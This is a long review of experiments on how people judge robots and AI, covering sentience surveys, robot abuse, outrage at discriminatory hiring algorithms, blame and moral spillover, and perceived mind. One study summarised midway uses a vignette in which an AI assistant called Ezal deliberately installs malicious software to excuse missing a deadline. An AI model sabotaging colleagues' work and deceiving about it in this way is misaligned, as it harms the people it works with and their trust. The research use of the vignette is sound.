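However, hesitation is an ambiguous measure. A story could make people hesitate longer because they imagine that the robot will suffer, because they don't want to look callous in front of the experimenter, or because the robot now seems too interesting to break. Comparing the robot with an equally cherished object that has no preferences, such as a vase with a long family history, might help. If people hesitated just as long before smashing the vase, the story's effect would have little to do with seeing the robot as a moral patient.

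### Who cares about AIs, and who thinks they are sentient

The patient reading would be more plausible if many people already gave machines moral consideration or thought they could feel. Pauketat and Anthis (2022), in *Predicting the Moral Consideration of Artificial Intelligences*, surveyed 300 Americans to find out who does. Four characteristics were the strongest predictors:

- *substratism*, a prejudice against AIs because they aren't made of biological material, which went with less moral consideration
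- identifying as a science fiction fan
- *techno-animism*, the belief that technological objects have a soul, a life force or some degree of personhood
- positive emotions towards AIs, such as admiration or compassion

The role of techno-animism fits the view that people object for the robot's sake, because something with a soul or life force is a natural candidate for moral concern. But these are correlations, and some are almost true by definition. For example, someone who thinks an AI matters less because of what it is made of has already partly judged its moral standing.

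Pauketat and Anthis also counted perceived mind as one of three dimensions of moral consideration. Their analysis separated it from the other two, which they call psychological expansion and practical consideration. This is another reason to measure perceived mind separately.

The broadest evidence on perceived sentience comes from the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, which the Sentience Institute has run in the United States since 2021. Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2024) analysed 3,500 responses from the 2021 and 2023 waves and found that perceived mind in AIs and moral concern for them had both risen.

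Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026), in *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*, report the third wave of a survey, from November and December 2024. They surveyed 1,099 people chosen to represent the adult population and another 1,510 through Prolific, the platform that Yang and colleagues used. The survey asked whether sentient robots or AIs exist and whether they are possible.

| Answer | Exist: representative | Exist: Prolific | Possible: representative | Possible: Prolific |
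|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 17% | 11% | 35% | 41% |
| No | 45% | 64% | 25% | 25% |
| Not sure | 38% | 25% | 40% | 34% |

Only about one American in six thought sentient AIs existed at the end of 2024. If people objected to robot abuse only when they were sure the robot could suffer, few would object. The 38% who weren't sure may matter more, since a person can reasonably want to protect something that *might* feel. But the question covers any robot or AI, and someone who suspects a chatbot is sentient may not think the same of a walking robot.

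Support for protecting AIs varies with the question. Ladak and colleagues, summarising earlier surveys, write that most people don't explicitly treat AIs as deserving moral consideration, but many "somewhat support" protecting them from cruel treatment and granting legal rights to sentient ones. People who support rights for sentient AIs may not think any existing robot can feel.

The best-known AIMS result is about preventing sentient AIs rather than protecting them. In 2024, 66% of the representative sample supported a ban on developing them, up from 62% in 2023 and 58% in 2021. Some supporters may want to prevent suffering, and others may be afraid of such machines. These percentages include people who "somewhat agree" and exclude people with no opinion, which makes support look larger.

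The Prolific sample showed less moral concern for AIs than the representative sample (an average of 2.51 versus 2.94), and differences in age, sex, income, politics and experience with AI explained only about 4% of the gap. Yang and colleagues, Ladak and colleagues, and Banks all recruited participants for their experiments through Prolific, so their averages may understate the general public's moral concern. Comparisons between randomly assigned groups should be less affected, unless the features of robots matter more to some kinds of people than to others.

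### How people say a robot can be wronged

Banks asked 442 people in the United States to write short stories about a human who treats a robot well or badly, instead of choosing from a fixed list of survey answers. Participants first watched a robot called Ray introduce itself. Ray was a humanoid, a six-legged machine resembling a spider, or a stationary device with one eye, but always used the same voice and script. Each participant wrote three stories, on themes such as care, betrayal or oppression.

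Banks sorted the human actions in these stories into themes. Physical attacks were the most common theme in stories about harm, with 131 mentions, compared with 54 for verbal attacks and 51 for treating Ray as an object. The stories about unfairness included excluding Ray from a team and unplugging it so that a man could charge his phone. One participant thought it unfair to harm a robot in a way that would void its warranty. In stories about betrayal, people shared Ray's secrets or abandoned it in a disaster.

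Most of these wrongs, such as betrayal and insult, need a victim with interests. Banks concludes that treating a robot morally often means including it in human life, while treating it immorally means setting it apart as a mere thing. This supports the patient reading, since the human in these stories wrongs Ray itself.

But the instructions already cast Ray as a victim. In the prompt about harm, Banks asked what it would look like for Ray to be treated "with harshness and disregard for its physical, mental or emotional well-being". She also excluded answers that completely rejected a prompt's premise, so the people most likely to say that nobody can wrong a robot had less influence on the results. The stories show that people can easily imagine a robot as a moral patient, but not how many people think a real robot is one.

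Some stories also support the view that people object because of the abuser's character. In one, a human films an oncoming vehicle destroying Ray and posts the video online. Banks classes such acts as exploitation involving *schadenfreude*, or pleasure in another's misfortune, which is a fault in the human even if Ray feels nothing. Other acts wrong people through the robot. For example, someone who teaches Ray to make racist remarks for a laugh corrupts Ray, if a robot can be corrupted, and also insults people.

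Banks didn't ask whether each act was wrong because of what it did to Ray, what it showed about the human, or its effects on others. A question after each story could have covered this with little extra effort.

### Whether cruelty to robots spreads

Some viewers in Yang and colleagues' study objected to robot abuse because they thought it could lead to cruelty towards living beings. Concern about the abuser's character can explain their anger even if this belief is false. But anyone who wants to restrict robot abuse on these grounds needs evidence that abusing robots leads to such cruelty.

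The evidence reviewed here indicates that people believe cruelty to robots spreads to living beings, but doesn't show that this happens. None of the experiments with Pleo, Cozmo and George tracked how an abuser later treated people or animals. Mamak presents Kant's claim that cruelty hardens people as a philosophical argument and doesn't test it.

A survey that found robot abusers to be more violent towards people would show that robot abuse is a sign of violence, but not that it causes violence. Aggressive people may kick whatever is nearby. To show that abusing robots makes people more callous, researchers would have to randomly assign some participants to mistreat a robot over several weeks and others to handle the same robot gently, then compare how both groups treat a person who annoys them in a seemingly unrelated task.

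Even then, a null result after a few weeks wouldn't rule out effects over years or on children. The experiment would also expose participants to the damage Kant feared, so an ethics board that took his argument seriously might reject it.

### Why both readings can be true

The patient and character readings are competing explanations of a particular person's anger, but both can be true of a population, and even of one person. People who see a man beat a dog, for example, usually pity the dog and despise the man. The reasons bystanders gave in the first Cozmo experiment included both pity for the robot and disapproval of how it was treated.

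The motives can also strengthen each other. Someone who thinks a robot might suffer will think worse of a person who ignores that possibility, and someone who already dislikes the abuser may be more inclined to see the robot as a victim. Features such as a humanlike face or a cry of pain can increase both pity for the robot and disgust at the abuser, so finding that these features affect people's reactions doesn't show which motive is responsible.

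People can also condemn cruelty to a robot without thinking it has a right to exist. Mamak points out that a farmer may legally kill his animals and still be punished for cruelty to them. Likewise, a person could readily sacrifice a robot to save a stranger and still be furious at someone who tortures one for fun. The dilemmas measure how much people value a robot's existence compared with human lives, while the abuse videos measure something closer to their attitude to cruelty.

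The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh would resist dividing people's motives in this way. In *Why Care About Robots?* (2018), he argues against reasoning about moral standing only from an entity's properties, and stresses the role of relationships, appearance and language. His point also applies to the wording of researchers' questions, because words such as "torture" and "abuse" already imply a victim and may create part of the concern that the questions are supposed to measure.

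### An experiment that would separate them

To tell whether people object for the robot's sake or because of the abuser's character, researchers need to vary the facts about the robot independently of the abuser's beliefs about it. All participants could watch the same clip of a man kicking a two-legged robot. Half would first read that engineers have established that the robot can feel pain, and half that it can't. Within each half, some would read that the man believes the robot can feel pain, and the others that he believes it can't.

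The table shows how angry people might be at the man if the baseline is 2 and the relevant motives can add another 2 points. The numbers are invented to illustrate the pattern.

| Robot can feel pain | Man believes it can | Patient reading | Character reading | Both equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Yes | No | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| No | Yes | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| No | No | 2 | 2 | 2 |

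Only the two middle rows separate the two explanations. If people are angrier at a man who unknowingly hurts a robot that can feel than at a man who wrongly thinks he is hurting one, they care mainly about the robot, and if the reverse is true, they care mainly about the man's character. Real answers would be less clear, partly because people excuse honest mistakes. People may feel sad rather than angry when a man unknowingly causes pain, so the researchers should measure sympathy for the robot as well.

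The man should own the robot and be about to scrap it, because otherwise some of the anger could be about damage to someone else's property. He should be alone, so that participants don't worry about the example he sets. A fifth group could watch him kick an equally expensive crate. If people are angrier about the robot than the crate even when they and the man all know the robot feels nothing, its lifelike form must matter for some other reason. Perhaps they think that anyone who can kick something so lifelike could also kick a person.

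Participants would then rate separately whether the man wronged the robot, whether he is a bad person and whether he is likely to hurt somebody in future. The experiment would need about 800 people across the four main groups to have a good chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations for either the robot's capacity or the man's belief. Detecting whether the effect of one depends on the other would take more people.

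The hardest part would be convincing participants that the robot can feel pain. Most readers in Wieringa and colleagues' study doubted that even the emotional George could feel much. If participants don't believe the description, the experiment can't fairly test whether people object for the robot's sake. Setting the story a few decades from now might help, because Pauketat and Anthis found that people attribute more emotional capacity to future AIs than to current ones.

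## Anger at machines that do harm

In the robot abuse experiments, the obvious target for people's anger was the person who kicked or stabbed the robot, because that person had beliefs and motives. When a machine harms a person, it's much less clear whom to be angry at.

Anger at a wrongdoer normally requires a harmful act, a bad motive and somebody to hold responsible. Amazon once developed an algorithm for screening job applicants that marked down CVs with phrases such as "women's chess club captain". This was clearly harmful to women, but the algorithm presumably didn't dislike them, and punishing it would have meant nothing to it. The people who built or chose it could be blamed, but they may not have known what it was doing.

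A motive is different from an intention. Two managers may both intend to reject a woman's application, one because he thinks her CV is weaker and the other because he doesn't want to work with women. Most people would be much angrier at the second manager. Hiring is a useful setting for research on anger at machines because observers usually have to infer a recruiter's motive.

### Less outrage at an algorithm

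In *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination* (2022), Bigman, Wilson and colleagues reported eight studies based on the Amazon case. They predicted an "algorithmic outrage deficit", meaning that people would be less outraged by discrimination when an algorithm was responsible. They also had reasons to expect the opposite, because an algorithm can reject thousands of applicants where a recruiter rejects hundreds, and people tend to judge unusual wrongs more harshly than familiar ones.

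In the main test, 770 Americans read about AeonTech, a fictional technology company that hired almost no women. An audit had found that either a human resources specialist or a self-learning algorithm called SigmaEvalu8 systematically rated women lower than men at the first stage of hiring. Participants then rated how angry, outraged and disgusted they were at the "discriminatory actions". Bigman and colleagues asked about the actions because people might find it odd to be angry at an algorithm.

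Average outrage was 61.1 out of 100 for the algorithm and 73.4 for the specialist, a gap of 0.42 standard deviations. But 61 is above the midpoint, so people were angry about the algorithm too.

The gap also appeared in other samples and for other kinds of discrimination.

| Participants | Discrimination by | Outrage gap (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,503 people in the UK | gender | 0.26 |
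| 783 people in the US and Canada | gender | 0.28 |
| 770 Americans | gender | 0.42 |
| 241 people | gender | 0.46 |
| 241 people | age | 0.34 |
| 240 people | race | 0.39 |
| 155 Norwegian technology workers | gender | 0.34 |
| 122 people | race | 0.80 |

The gap was smallest in the largest sample, which was also roughly representative of the UK population, and largest in the smallest sample. The true effect is therefore probably closer to 0.3 than to 0.8.

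In two of the studies, Bigman and colleagues found no significant difference at first (p = 0.098 and p = 0.115) and then recruited more participants. This raises the risk of a false positive, because researchers who stop when they get a significant result have several chances to find one. However, they registered each extension in advance, and the result in the main test is far too strong for repeated testing to explain.

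Ignorance about algorithms doesn't seem to explain the gap either. The Norwegian technology workers who said they knew little about AI were about as outraged by the algorithm as by the human. The gap appeared only among those with average or greater knowledge. In the British sample, the gap was clear among men but only borderline among women (p = 0.052). Bigman and colleagues hadn't planned that comparison, so it needs replication.

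### Whether motive explains the gap

Bigman and colleagues argue that people are less outraged by an algorithm's discrimination because they see less prejudice behind it. In the main test, participants rated the algorithm's prejudiced motivation at 59.4 and the specialist's at 74.7. In a mediation analysis, this difference accounted for the whole outrage gap. People also thought the algorithm's discrimination was less intentional, but the difference in perceived motive still helped explain the gap after controlling for intention.

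The algorithm's score of 59.4 is surprisingly high for something that supposedly has no motives, but the scale partly measures how biased the decisions seem. Two of its four items are that the algorithm "is sexist" and "is prejudiced", and someone can agree with both just because its ratings are unfair to women. The other two, that it dislikes women and doesn't want to hire them for high-skilled jobs, are more directly about motive.

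Mediation analysis also can't show that perceived motive causes outrage, so Bigman and colleagues tried to change that perception directly. In one study, some participants read that the algorithm came from a male-run company that was hostile to women, and others read that it came from a female-run company that treated both sexes equally. A third group read nothing about the programmers, and a fourth read about a human recruiter.

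| Who discriminated | Prejudiced motive (1–7) | Outrage (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Human recruiter | 5.10 | 5.85 |
| Algorithm from the sexist company | 5.05 | 5.83 |
| Algorithm, programmers not mentioned | 4.20 | 5.52 |
| Algorithm from the egalitarian company | 3.79 | 4.96 |

People were as outraged by the sexist company's algorithm as by the human recruiter. This is the best evidence for the motive explanation, because the researchers randomly varied how the programmers were described. But outrage didn't closely follow perceived motive. Compared with the algorithm whose programmers weren't mentioned, the sexist company's algorithm raised perceived motive by 0.85 points and outrage by only 0.31. The egalitarian company's algorithm lowered perceived motive by 0.41 points and outrage by 0.56. Bigman and colleagues acknowledge that readers may have judged the algorithm by how much they liked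 the company.

### A more humanlike algorithm

Another study varied how human the algorithm seemed without mentioning its programmers. Half of the 737 participants read that the algorithm, SigmaEvalu8, was "just like a human being", with its own tastes, feelings and opinions about applicants. The other half read that it was a mathematical tool.

The humanlike description raised ratings of how human the algorithm seemed from 19.9 to 40.2 out of 100, and ratings of its prejudiced motive from 46.4 to 59.8. But outrage was almost identical, at 51.8 for the humanlike algorithm and 52.1 for the tool.

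Bigman and colleagues interpret this as two effects that cancel out: a humanlike algorithm makes people angrier because it seems more prejudiced, but less angry because it inspires trust and forgiveness. This interpretation has the same weakness as the analysis of George, the stabbed robot, because the two opposite paths can appear even if nobody becomes more forgiving. In their general discussion, they also write that the humanlike description increased outrage, but there was no overall increase.

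This result counts against the idea that perceived mind makes people angrier at a harmful machine. It also counts against the motive explanation, because perceived motive rose by 13 points, nearly as much as the 15-point gap between algorithm and human in the main test, but outrage didn't change. The effect of the programmers' identity may therefore depend more on the programmers than on any motive people saw in the algorithm.

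The study provides little evidence about humanlike *form* because SigmaEvalu8 has no body. To test form, researchers could show people the same harmful act done by a boxy robot and by a humanoid, then measure anger at the robot, its maker and its owner separately.

### When people see more sexism in the algorithm

By contrast, Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson (2022), in *People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans*, found across four studies with 1,252 participants that people thought an algorithm was *more* motivated by sexism than a human who took the same discriminatory action. Yochanan Bigman worked on both projects, so the conflicting results don't come from rival labs with different research practices.

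The two sets of results conflict directly on motive, but not necessarily on outrage. Surdel and colleagues' work is a conference poster, and they report neither outrage nor the size of the difference in its abstract. If anger rises with perceived prejudice, people should have been angrier at the algorithm in these studies. But making SigmaEvalu8 humanlike increased perceived prejudice without increasing outrage.

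The abstract also doesn't describe the stories that participants read, so explanations for the conflict are guesses. Bigman and colleagues' results suggest two. First, mentioning sexist programmers closed the gap in perceived motive between algorithm and human, so a story that draws attention to who built or trained the algorithm might reverse that gap. Second, the human in the comparison matters. People may assume that a woman who rejects female applicants isn't prejudiced against women, so an algorithm could easily seem more sexist than she does.

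Participants may also have had different ideas about how algorithms come to discriminate. Bigman and colleagues asked 183 people whether a biased hiring algorithm had learned to copy past decisions, to follow its programmers' views or to decide independently, and people agreed about equally with all three. With opinions this unsettled, small changes in wording could strongly affect whether people see an algorithm as sexist.

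Boston University's *Can the Bias in Algorithms Help Us See Our Own?* describes an experiment in which participants given the chance to correct bias in ratings were more likely to correct an algorithm's than their own. This doesn't explain why an algorithm would seem more sexist than another person, because people have a reason to overlook their own bias but not a stranger's.

Researchers have found the outrage deficit in many samples, but the difference in perceived motive that is supposed to cause it seems to depend on details of the story. The explanation will remain less well established than the deficit until someone tests both kinds of story in a single experiment.

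### Accidents and open attacks

Outside hiring, people sometimes blame machines more than humans. *The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024) summarises research in which people blamed self-driving cars more than human drivers for accidents. In one of these experiments, 248 people read about crashes and blamed the car more than a human driver whether or not the victim survived. But in another, 513 people read about decisions that put others at risk, and when harm resulted they blamed an AI less than a human or a corporation.

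This may be partly because people judge human acts as either deliberate or accidental, but see a moderate degree of intention in machines in both cases. A driver who accidentally hits a pedestrian can say he didn't mean to, and people mostly excuse him. They are less willing to excuse a self-driving car for the same accident. When an act looks deliberate, as in discrimination, a person can't use that excuse, so a machine seems less guilty by comparison.

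If an act's motive is obvious, people may judge a machine and a human the same way. In the third experiment in *Robots as Malevolent Moral Agents*, Swiderska and Küster showed 129 people an animation in which a robot or a human either kicked an elderly man in the back or ran to help him as he fell. People rated the kick as extremely wrong. Their moral ratings and their ratings of how intentional the act was didn't differ detectably between the robot and the human.

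Similar judgements appear across several kinds of wrongdoing. In an online experiment, 402 Americans watched either a humanoid robot or a young woman answer moral dilemmas. The answers either upheld or violated norms of care, fairness, loyalty, authority, purity and liberty. Participants rated the answers that violated norms about equally bad whether the robot or the woman gave them.

When 92 people put the same dilemmas to Ray in person, they judged the robot more harshly than the woman for only one kind of answer. They rated the robot's unfair answers 2.14 out of 7 for goodness and the woman's 4.38. But only 34 people met the woman, and the two groups may have differed in other ways. The robot was too large to move between sessions, so earlier participants met the robot and later ones met the woman. In most of the dilemmas, these participants also held Ray more responsible for bad answers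 than for good ones, whether Ray was a robot or a woman.

These experiments measured wrongness and responsibility but not anger. People might think a robot's kick is as wrong as a man's and still be less angry about it.

### Where the anger goes

People might direct their anger at a machine's maker or owner instead of the machine. Manoli and colleagues cite research in which people blamed service robots for mistakes less than they blamed the firms that used them. They also cite Stuart and Kneer's argument that bad outcomes make people look beyond the AI for a human who can be held responsible for the harm.

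But people can blame a company more than its robot and still be no angrier at that company than at a company whose employee did the same thing. Bigman and colleagues tested this by asking 458 people to rate their outrage at AeonTech's hiring practices before and after learning about the discrimination.

| Outrage at the company (0–100) | Before | After | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used an algorithm | 23.6 | 64.5 | 40.9 |
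| Used a human specialist | 11.4 | 60.2 | 48.7 |

Before they knew of any discrimination, people already disliked the company's use of an algorithm. Learning about the discrimination then increased their outrage less than it did when the company used a human specialist. The final levels of outrage didn't differ significantly (p = 0.144), so there is no clear evidence that people were angrier at the company because there was no human specialist to blame. But the first measurement may have influenced the second, since people who had just objected to the algorithm might have wanted to give consistent answers.

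When each participant compared two companies directly, they were slightly less harsh on the one where an algorithm discriminated than on the one where a human did (54.4 versus 59.7 on a scale combining blame, punishment and anger). Using an algorithm also reduced the credit a company got for hiring more women than its competitors (41.9 versus 50.8).

Bigman and colleagues told 225 men that rejected applicants were suing AeonTech for intentional discrimination. The men rated the company's liability at 49.1 out of 100 when an algorithm had evaluated the applicants and 66.6 when a human had. This difference of 0.61 standard deviations is larger than the difference in outrage in the main test.

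The wording of the legal question probably contributed to that gap. Participants read that this type of lawsuit requires proof of intentional prejudice just after rating how prejudiced the algorithm or specialist was. People who doubt that software can be prejudiced would probably reject such a claim, even if they think the company behaved terribly. A claim that didn't require intent might give a different result, and so might a sample that included women.

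There is limited evidence on whether people want to punish the machine itself. Bigman and colleagues found no significant difference between how much the Norwegian technology workers wanted to fire the human recruiter and how much they wanted to discard the algorithm. But the two are not quite equivalent, because firing someone can be a punishment, while people may want to discard a faulty algorithm for the same reason they would replace a faulty brake.

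### Whether a harmful robot seems to have less of a mind

Moral typecasting predicts that people will see plenty of agency in a harmful robot, because harming someone makes it a moral agent. Research on dehumanisation predicts the opposite, since people tend to deny human qualities to those who behave cruelly. Swiderska and Küster tested these predictions in three experiments and concluded that the results consistently favoured dehumanisation, but the results were less consistent than they claimed.

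In the first study, 125 people read about an elderly man who tripped and a care robot that either attacked him or failed to support him. People attributed less agency and consciousness to the robot that attacked, but not detectably less experience. Strangely, they didn't rate the attack as significantly more intentional than the failure to help, and both ratings were well below the midpoint (2.86 and 2.40 out of 7). They may have thought the attacking robot was broken. A broken robot has less control over its actions, so people could reasonably give it a lower agency score without dehumanising it.

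The agency scale also included understanding other people and knowing right from wrong. A care robot that attacks the person it is looking after shows little sign of either, so its lower score may partly just reflect what it did.

In the second experiment, 112 people saw a picture of a robot that used a club to threaten the man, reached out to help him or did nothing. Ratings of agency and consciousness didn't differ significantly between the three robots. People attributed more experience to the helpful robot (3.39) than to the threatening one (2.67) or the one that did nothing (2.42). The threatening robot scored no lower than the passive one, so the difference seems to come from kindness raising perceived mind rather than malice lowering it.

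The animations in the third experiment produced the clearest difference. People attributed less agency, experience and consciousness to a robot that kicked the man than to one that helped him. The same was true when a human did the kicking or helping, with no sign that the difference was larger for the robot. But there was no neutral version, so the difference could also have arisen because helping raised the ratings.

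The robot's presence may also have made the harm seem smaller. People thought the elderly man suffered less when the other character was a robot (5.68 out of 7) than when it was a human (6.09). Swiderska and Küster conclude that the same injury seems less painful when a robot inflicts it. But those averages include the animations in which the robot or human helped the man, so we can't tell from them whether the difference applies to the kick.

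### Wrongdoing and moral status

Manoli and colleagues tested whether people think a machine deserves less moral concern after it has done something wrong. In their second experiment, 684 Americans read about Ezal, described as either "a human assistant" or "a smart artificial assistant", in an office with an important deadline. Ezal either follows standard procedure or deliberately installs malicious software to have an excuse for falling behind. The software disrupts everyone's work and gets colleagues into trouble. Unlike the hiring stories, this one explicitly gives Ezal a selfish motive, even when Ezal is an AI.

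Participants rated how likely Ezal was to act immorally and how much Ezal deserved moral concern, such as respectful treatment. They then made the same ratings for AIs in general and humans in general.

| Moral patiency (1–7) | Ezal behaved normally | Ezal sabotaged work | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ezal, as an AI | 4.89 | 3.64 | −1.25 |
| Ezal, as a human | 6.45 | 4.76 | −1.69 |
| AIs in general | 4.28 | 3.65 | −0.63 |
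| Humans in general | 6.59 | 6.34 | −0.25 |

People thought Ezal deserved less moral concern after the sabotage, and the drop was larger for the human than for the AI. About half of the AI's drop extended to AIs in general, an effect called *moral spillover*. Manoli and colleagues report no such spillover for humans and call the difference a double standard. They suggest that people see AIs as much alike but know how varied humans are.

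The double standard is clear in people's expectations of immoral behaviour. After reading about the sabotage, they thought AIs in general were more likely to act immorally (3.61 versus 2.51), but hardly changed their view of humans (4.15 versus 4.05).

The difference between AIs and humans is less clear for moral patiency. The published test found no significant loss for humans in general (p = 0.47), but the drop of 0.25 is about 3.5 times its standard error, which would normally be highly significant. The test probably used the average spread of all four groups, and ratings of AIs varied about twice as much as ratings of humans. Relative to the spread of each set of ratings, the losses are similar, at roughly 0.45 standard deviations for AIs and 0.39 for humans. Human wrongdoing therefore seems to have had some spillover too.

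In their first experiment, with an unnamed assistant, Manoli and colleagues found spillover of about the same size to chatbot assistants and human personal assistants. They also write that the chatbot's reputation suffered more than the human's, but average expectations of immoral behaviour rose less for the chatbot (1.90 points) than for the human (2.63 points).

Spillover also occurs with mistakes that aren't moral wrongs. Manoli and colleagues cite 13 experiments, with more than 3,000 participants, on errors in handling government welfare. An AI's errors lowered people's opinion of other AIs more than a human official's errors lowered their opinion of other officials. Both lines of research measured reactions just after people read a story, so they can't show how long the effect lasts.

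### A test of moral typecasting

Moral typecasting predicts the loss of moral concern for Ezal. The sabotage made people see Ezal as more of a moral agent, and they then treated Ezal as less of a moral patient. But people may simply care less about wrongdoers. Manoli and colleagues cite experiments in which people had less sympathy for humans who had behaved immorally, even when that behaviour had nothing to do with why they needed help.

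The two explanations imply different responses to machines that do good. If being a moral agent of any kind makes an entity less of a patient, people should show less concern for a machine that does good than for one that does nothing. If people only withdraw concern from wrongdoers, they should show at least as much. Manoli and colleagues did not test a version in which Ezal did something admirable, but other results favour the second explanation. In the choices that Ladak and colleagues studied, acting on moral judgements did more than any other feature to make harming an AI seem wrong. People also credited Swiderska and Küster's helpful robot with more capacity to feel than the one that did nothing, although typecasting implies that heroes seem less sensitive.

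People who attribute more moral agency to a robot also tend to attribute more moral patiency to it. In an online experiment where people reacted to humans treating a robot morally or immorally, this was true for both kinds of treatment.

That correlation is weaker evidence against typecasting than it may seem, because people differ in how generously they rate robots. Suppose Anna gives a robot 5 for agency and 5 for patiency, while Ben gives it 2 for both. If the robot then does something that makes it seem more of an agent to both of them, Anna might change her ratings to 6 and 4, and Ben might change his to 3 and 1. Both have raised agency and lowered patiency, as typecasting predicts, but the two ratings are still perfectly correlated across the two people. General first impressions, like those Banks found in *Mixed evidence of a Moral Mind Heuristic in Zero-History HRI*, can have a similar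 effect.

A proper test would measure both ratings in the same people before and after a robot does something good, bad or neutral. It should also measure anger, which neither Manoli and colleagues nor Swiderska and Küster did. People might deny a robot moral concern because they are angry at it, or they might decide that it deserves none and feel little anger.

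## Perceived mind and the wish to keep a robot close or distant

People differ in how close they are willing to be to robots, even though most robots they meet haven't harmed anyone. One reason may be that some people see more of a mind in a robot than others do. This could make them want to be closer to the robot or farther from it, because a robot that seems to think and feel might be better company but might also seem harder to predict or control.

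In three studies published in 2024, Banks used the humanoid version of Ray to test the link. She combined perceived mind with moral agency, moral patiency and trustworthiness because, in earlier research, people who rated a robot highly on one of these tended to rate it highly on the others.

### One impression or four judgements

Banks explains these correlations by a *moral mind heuristic*, a mental shortcut. It takes effort to decide separately whether an unfamiliar robot can think, tell right from wrong, suffer and be relied on, so people may instead form one quick impression of the robot and answer all four questions from it.

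Banks set three tests for the heuristic:

1. The four judgements should rise and fall together, whichever of them people think about first.
2. A cue that brings the idea to mind, which psychologists call a *prime*, should strengthen the overall impression.
3. The impression should influence some further judgement. Banks chose preferred social distance.

For the first test, 422 Americans read a statement that affirmed or denied one of the four attributes, for example that the robot had "no authentic intelligence". They then watched a video of Ray introducing itself and rated how much they agreed that Ray has a mind, is capable of morality, can experience pain and is trustworthy. All four ratings correlated positively with one another, and affirmations led to higher ratings than denials. The choice of attribute in the statement made no significant difference (p = 0.058), so Banks concluded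 that the judgements change together.

The evidence for a single impression is weaker than this suggests. The correlations ranged from 0.17 to 0.51, so even the most strongly correlated ratings shared only about a quarter of their variation. The comparison between attributes also pooled the affirmations with the denials, as the published degrees of freedom show. If reading that Ray has a mind raises mind ratings by a point, and reading that it has none lowers them by a point, the two changes cancel out in the pooled average.

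A better test is whether each statement changed the rating of the attribute it named more than it changed the other three ratings. Banks's check on the statements suggests that it did, since each rating was highest among people who had just read an affirmation of that attribute and lowest among those who had read a denial of it.

Koban and Banks (2024), in *It feels, therefore it is*, also found that these judgements do not always go together. They reanalysed six studies of one humanoid robot, with 967 participants in total, to see which perceived capacities predicted whether people said the robot had a mind. People who thought the robot could feel emotions were moderately more likely to say yes. Perceived ability to sense and act was at most weakly linked to the answer, and perceived ability to understand others and tell right from wrong did not predict it. If mind and morality formed a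 single impression, that last capacity should have been a good predictor.

### From the impression to social distance

Banks's second study, with 400 new participants, covered the other two tests. Participants first rated a magazine cover in what looked like an unrelated task. Half saw the prime, a made-up issue of *Popular Science* with headlines about good and decent robots, and the other half saw a fashion magazine. All participants then watched a video of either Ray or a woman who gave nearly the same speech and copied the robot's delivery.

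Participants rated Ray or the woman on the same four statements, and Banks averaged the answers into one score. They also chose how much physical, relational and conversational distance they would want if they met Ray or the woman in person. Banks averaged these choices too, on a scale from 1 to 6 where 6 is the greatest distance.

People wanted more distance from the robot (3.40) than from the woman (2.75), a gap of about 0.6 standard deviations. They also gave the robot a far lower combined score for mind, morality and trust.

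| Combined score (1–7) | Fashion magazine | Robot magazine |
|---|---|---|
| Robot | 2.83 | 2.99 |
| Woman | 5.68 | 5.33 |

The robot magazine narrowed the gap between robot and woman by 0.51 points (p = 0.032), which Banks counts as passing the second test. But about two-thirds of the narrowing came from lower ratings of the woman. The robot's ratings rose by 0.16 points, with a p-value of about 0.3 by a rough calculation from the published test, so there is little evidence that the magazine strengthened people's impression of the robot.

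The four ratings agreed with one another more closely for the woman than for the robot. McDonald's omega, which measures this consistency, was 0.86 for the woman and 0.80 for the robot. Banks had predicted the opposite, reasoning that people have few established ways of judging a machine's morals. The pattern may therefore be an ordinary halo effect, in which one good quality improves people's opinion of the rest, rather than a shortcut they use especially for robots.

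The third test was more successful, with each extra point on the combined score associated with 0.413 points less preferred distance. People who rated Ray two points higher would therefore want it about 0.8 points closer, on average, on the six-point scale.

### At equal scores, the robot may be closer

Banks tested whether the combined score mediated the effect of seeing the robot on preferred distance. Among people who saw the fashion magazine, the robot scored 2.851 points lower than the woman. Each additional point was associated with 0.413 points less distance, so the indirect effect of seeing the robot was about 1.18 points more distance. The direct effect was 0.438 points less distance.

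| Effect of seeing the robot instead of the woman | Fashion magazine | Robot magazine |
|---|---|---|
| Change in combined score | −2.85 | −2.34 |
| Indirect effect on distance | +1.18 | +0.97 |
| Direct effect on distance | −0.44 | −0.39 |
| Total effect on distance | +0.74 | +0.58 |

Banks coded the woman as 0 and the robot as 1, and higher scores mean more distance. A negative direct effect should therefore mean that people wanted the robot closer than the woman when they judged the two equal in mind, morality and trustworthiness. Banks instead interprets it as robots eliciting greater distance, citing the raw averages of 3.40 for the robot and 2.75 for the woman.

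The published numbers fit the first reading, in which the direct effects are negative. The two totals then average 0.66, almost exactly the raw gap of 0.65. If the direct effects were positive, the totals would be about 1.62 and 1.36, more than twice the gap Banks observed. People wanted more distance from the robot overall, but on this reading its low scores for mind, morality and trust more than account for that.

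This doesn't show that people prefer robots to equally impressive humans, because the two sets of scores were so far apart that the robot and the woman can rarely have received the same one. A score of 4 was low for the woman and high for the robot, so comparing them at that score means comparing people who disliked the woman with people who admired the robot. A low score may also mean something different for each, because a woman who seems to have no morals is alarming, while many people don't expect a robot to have any.

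Banks also reports that the robot magazine reduced the direct effect and counts the corresponding hypothesis as supported. But the change was 0.046 points (p = 0.802), so the data don't support the hypothesis.

### Why the path may not be causal

Banks randomly assigned the video and the magazine but measured the combined score, so the path from that score to distance is a correlation between two sets of answers that the same people gave within a few minutes. Someone who grew up with friendly robots in films may trust Ray more and also be happier to stand next to it, even if neither attitude causes the other. Wanting a robot's company could also make people more willing to see a mind in it.

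The two measures also overlap. The closest level of conversational distance is sharing deep secrets, which few people would do with somebody they don't trust. Trustworthiness makes up a quarter of the combined score, so some of the correlation probably comes from asking nearly the same question twice. Since the score also includes morality and pain, the path can't show what perceived mind contributes by itself.

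Banks assigned the magazine covers at random, so they could have provided causal evidence. But the robot magazine raised the robot's score by only 0.16 points. If each point of score reduces distance by 0.413 points, that increase would reduce distance by about 0.07 points, which is far too little to detect with some 200 people watching the robot.

### Persuading people that robots could have minds

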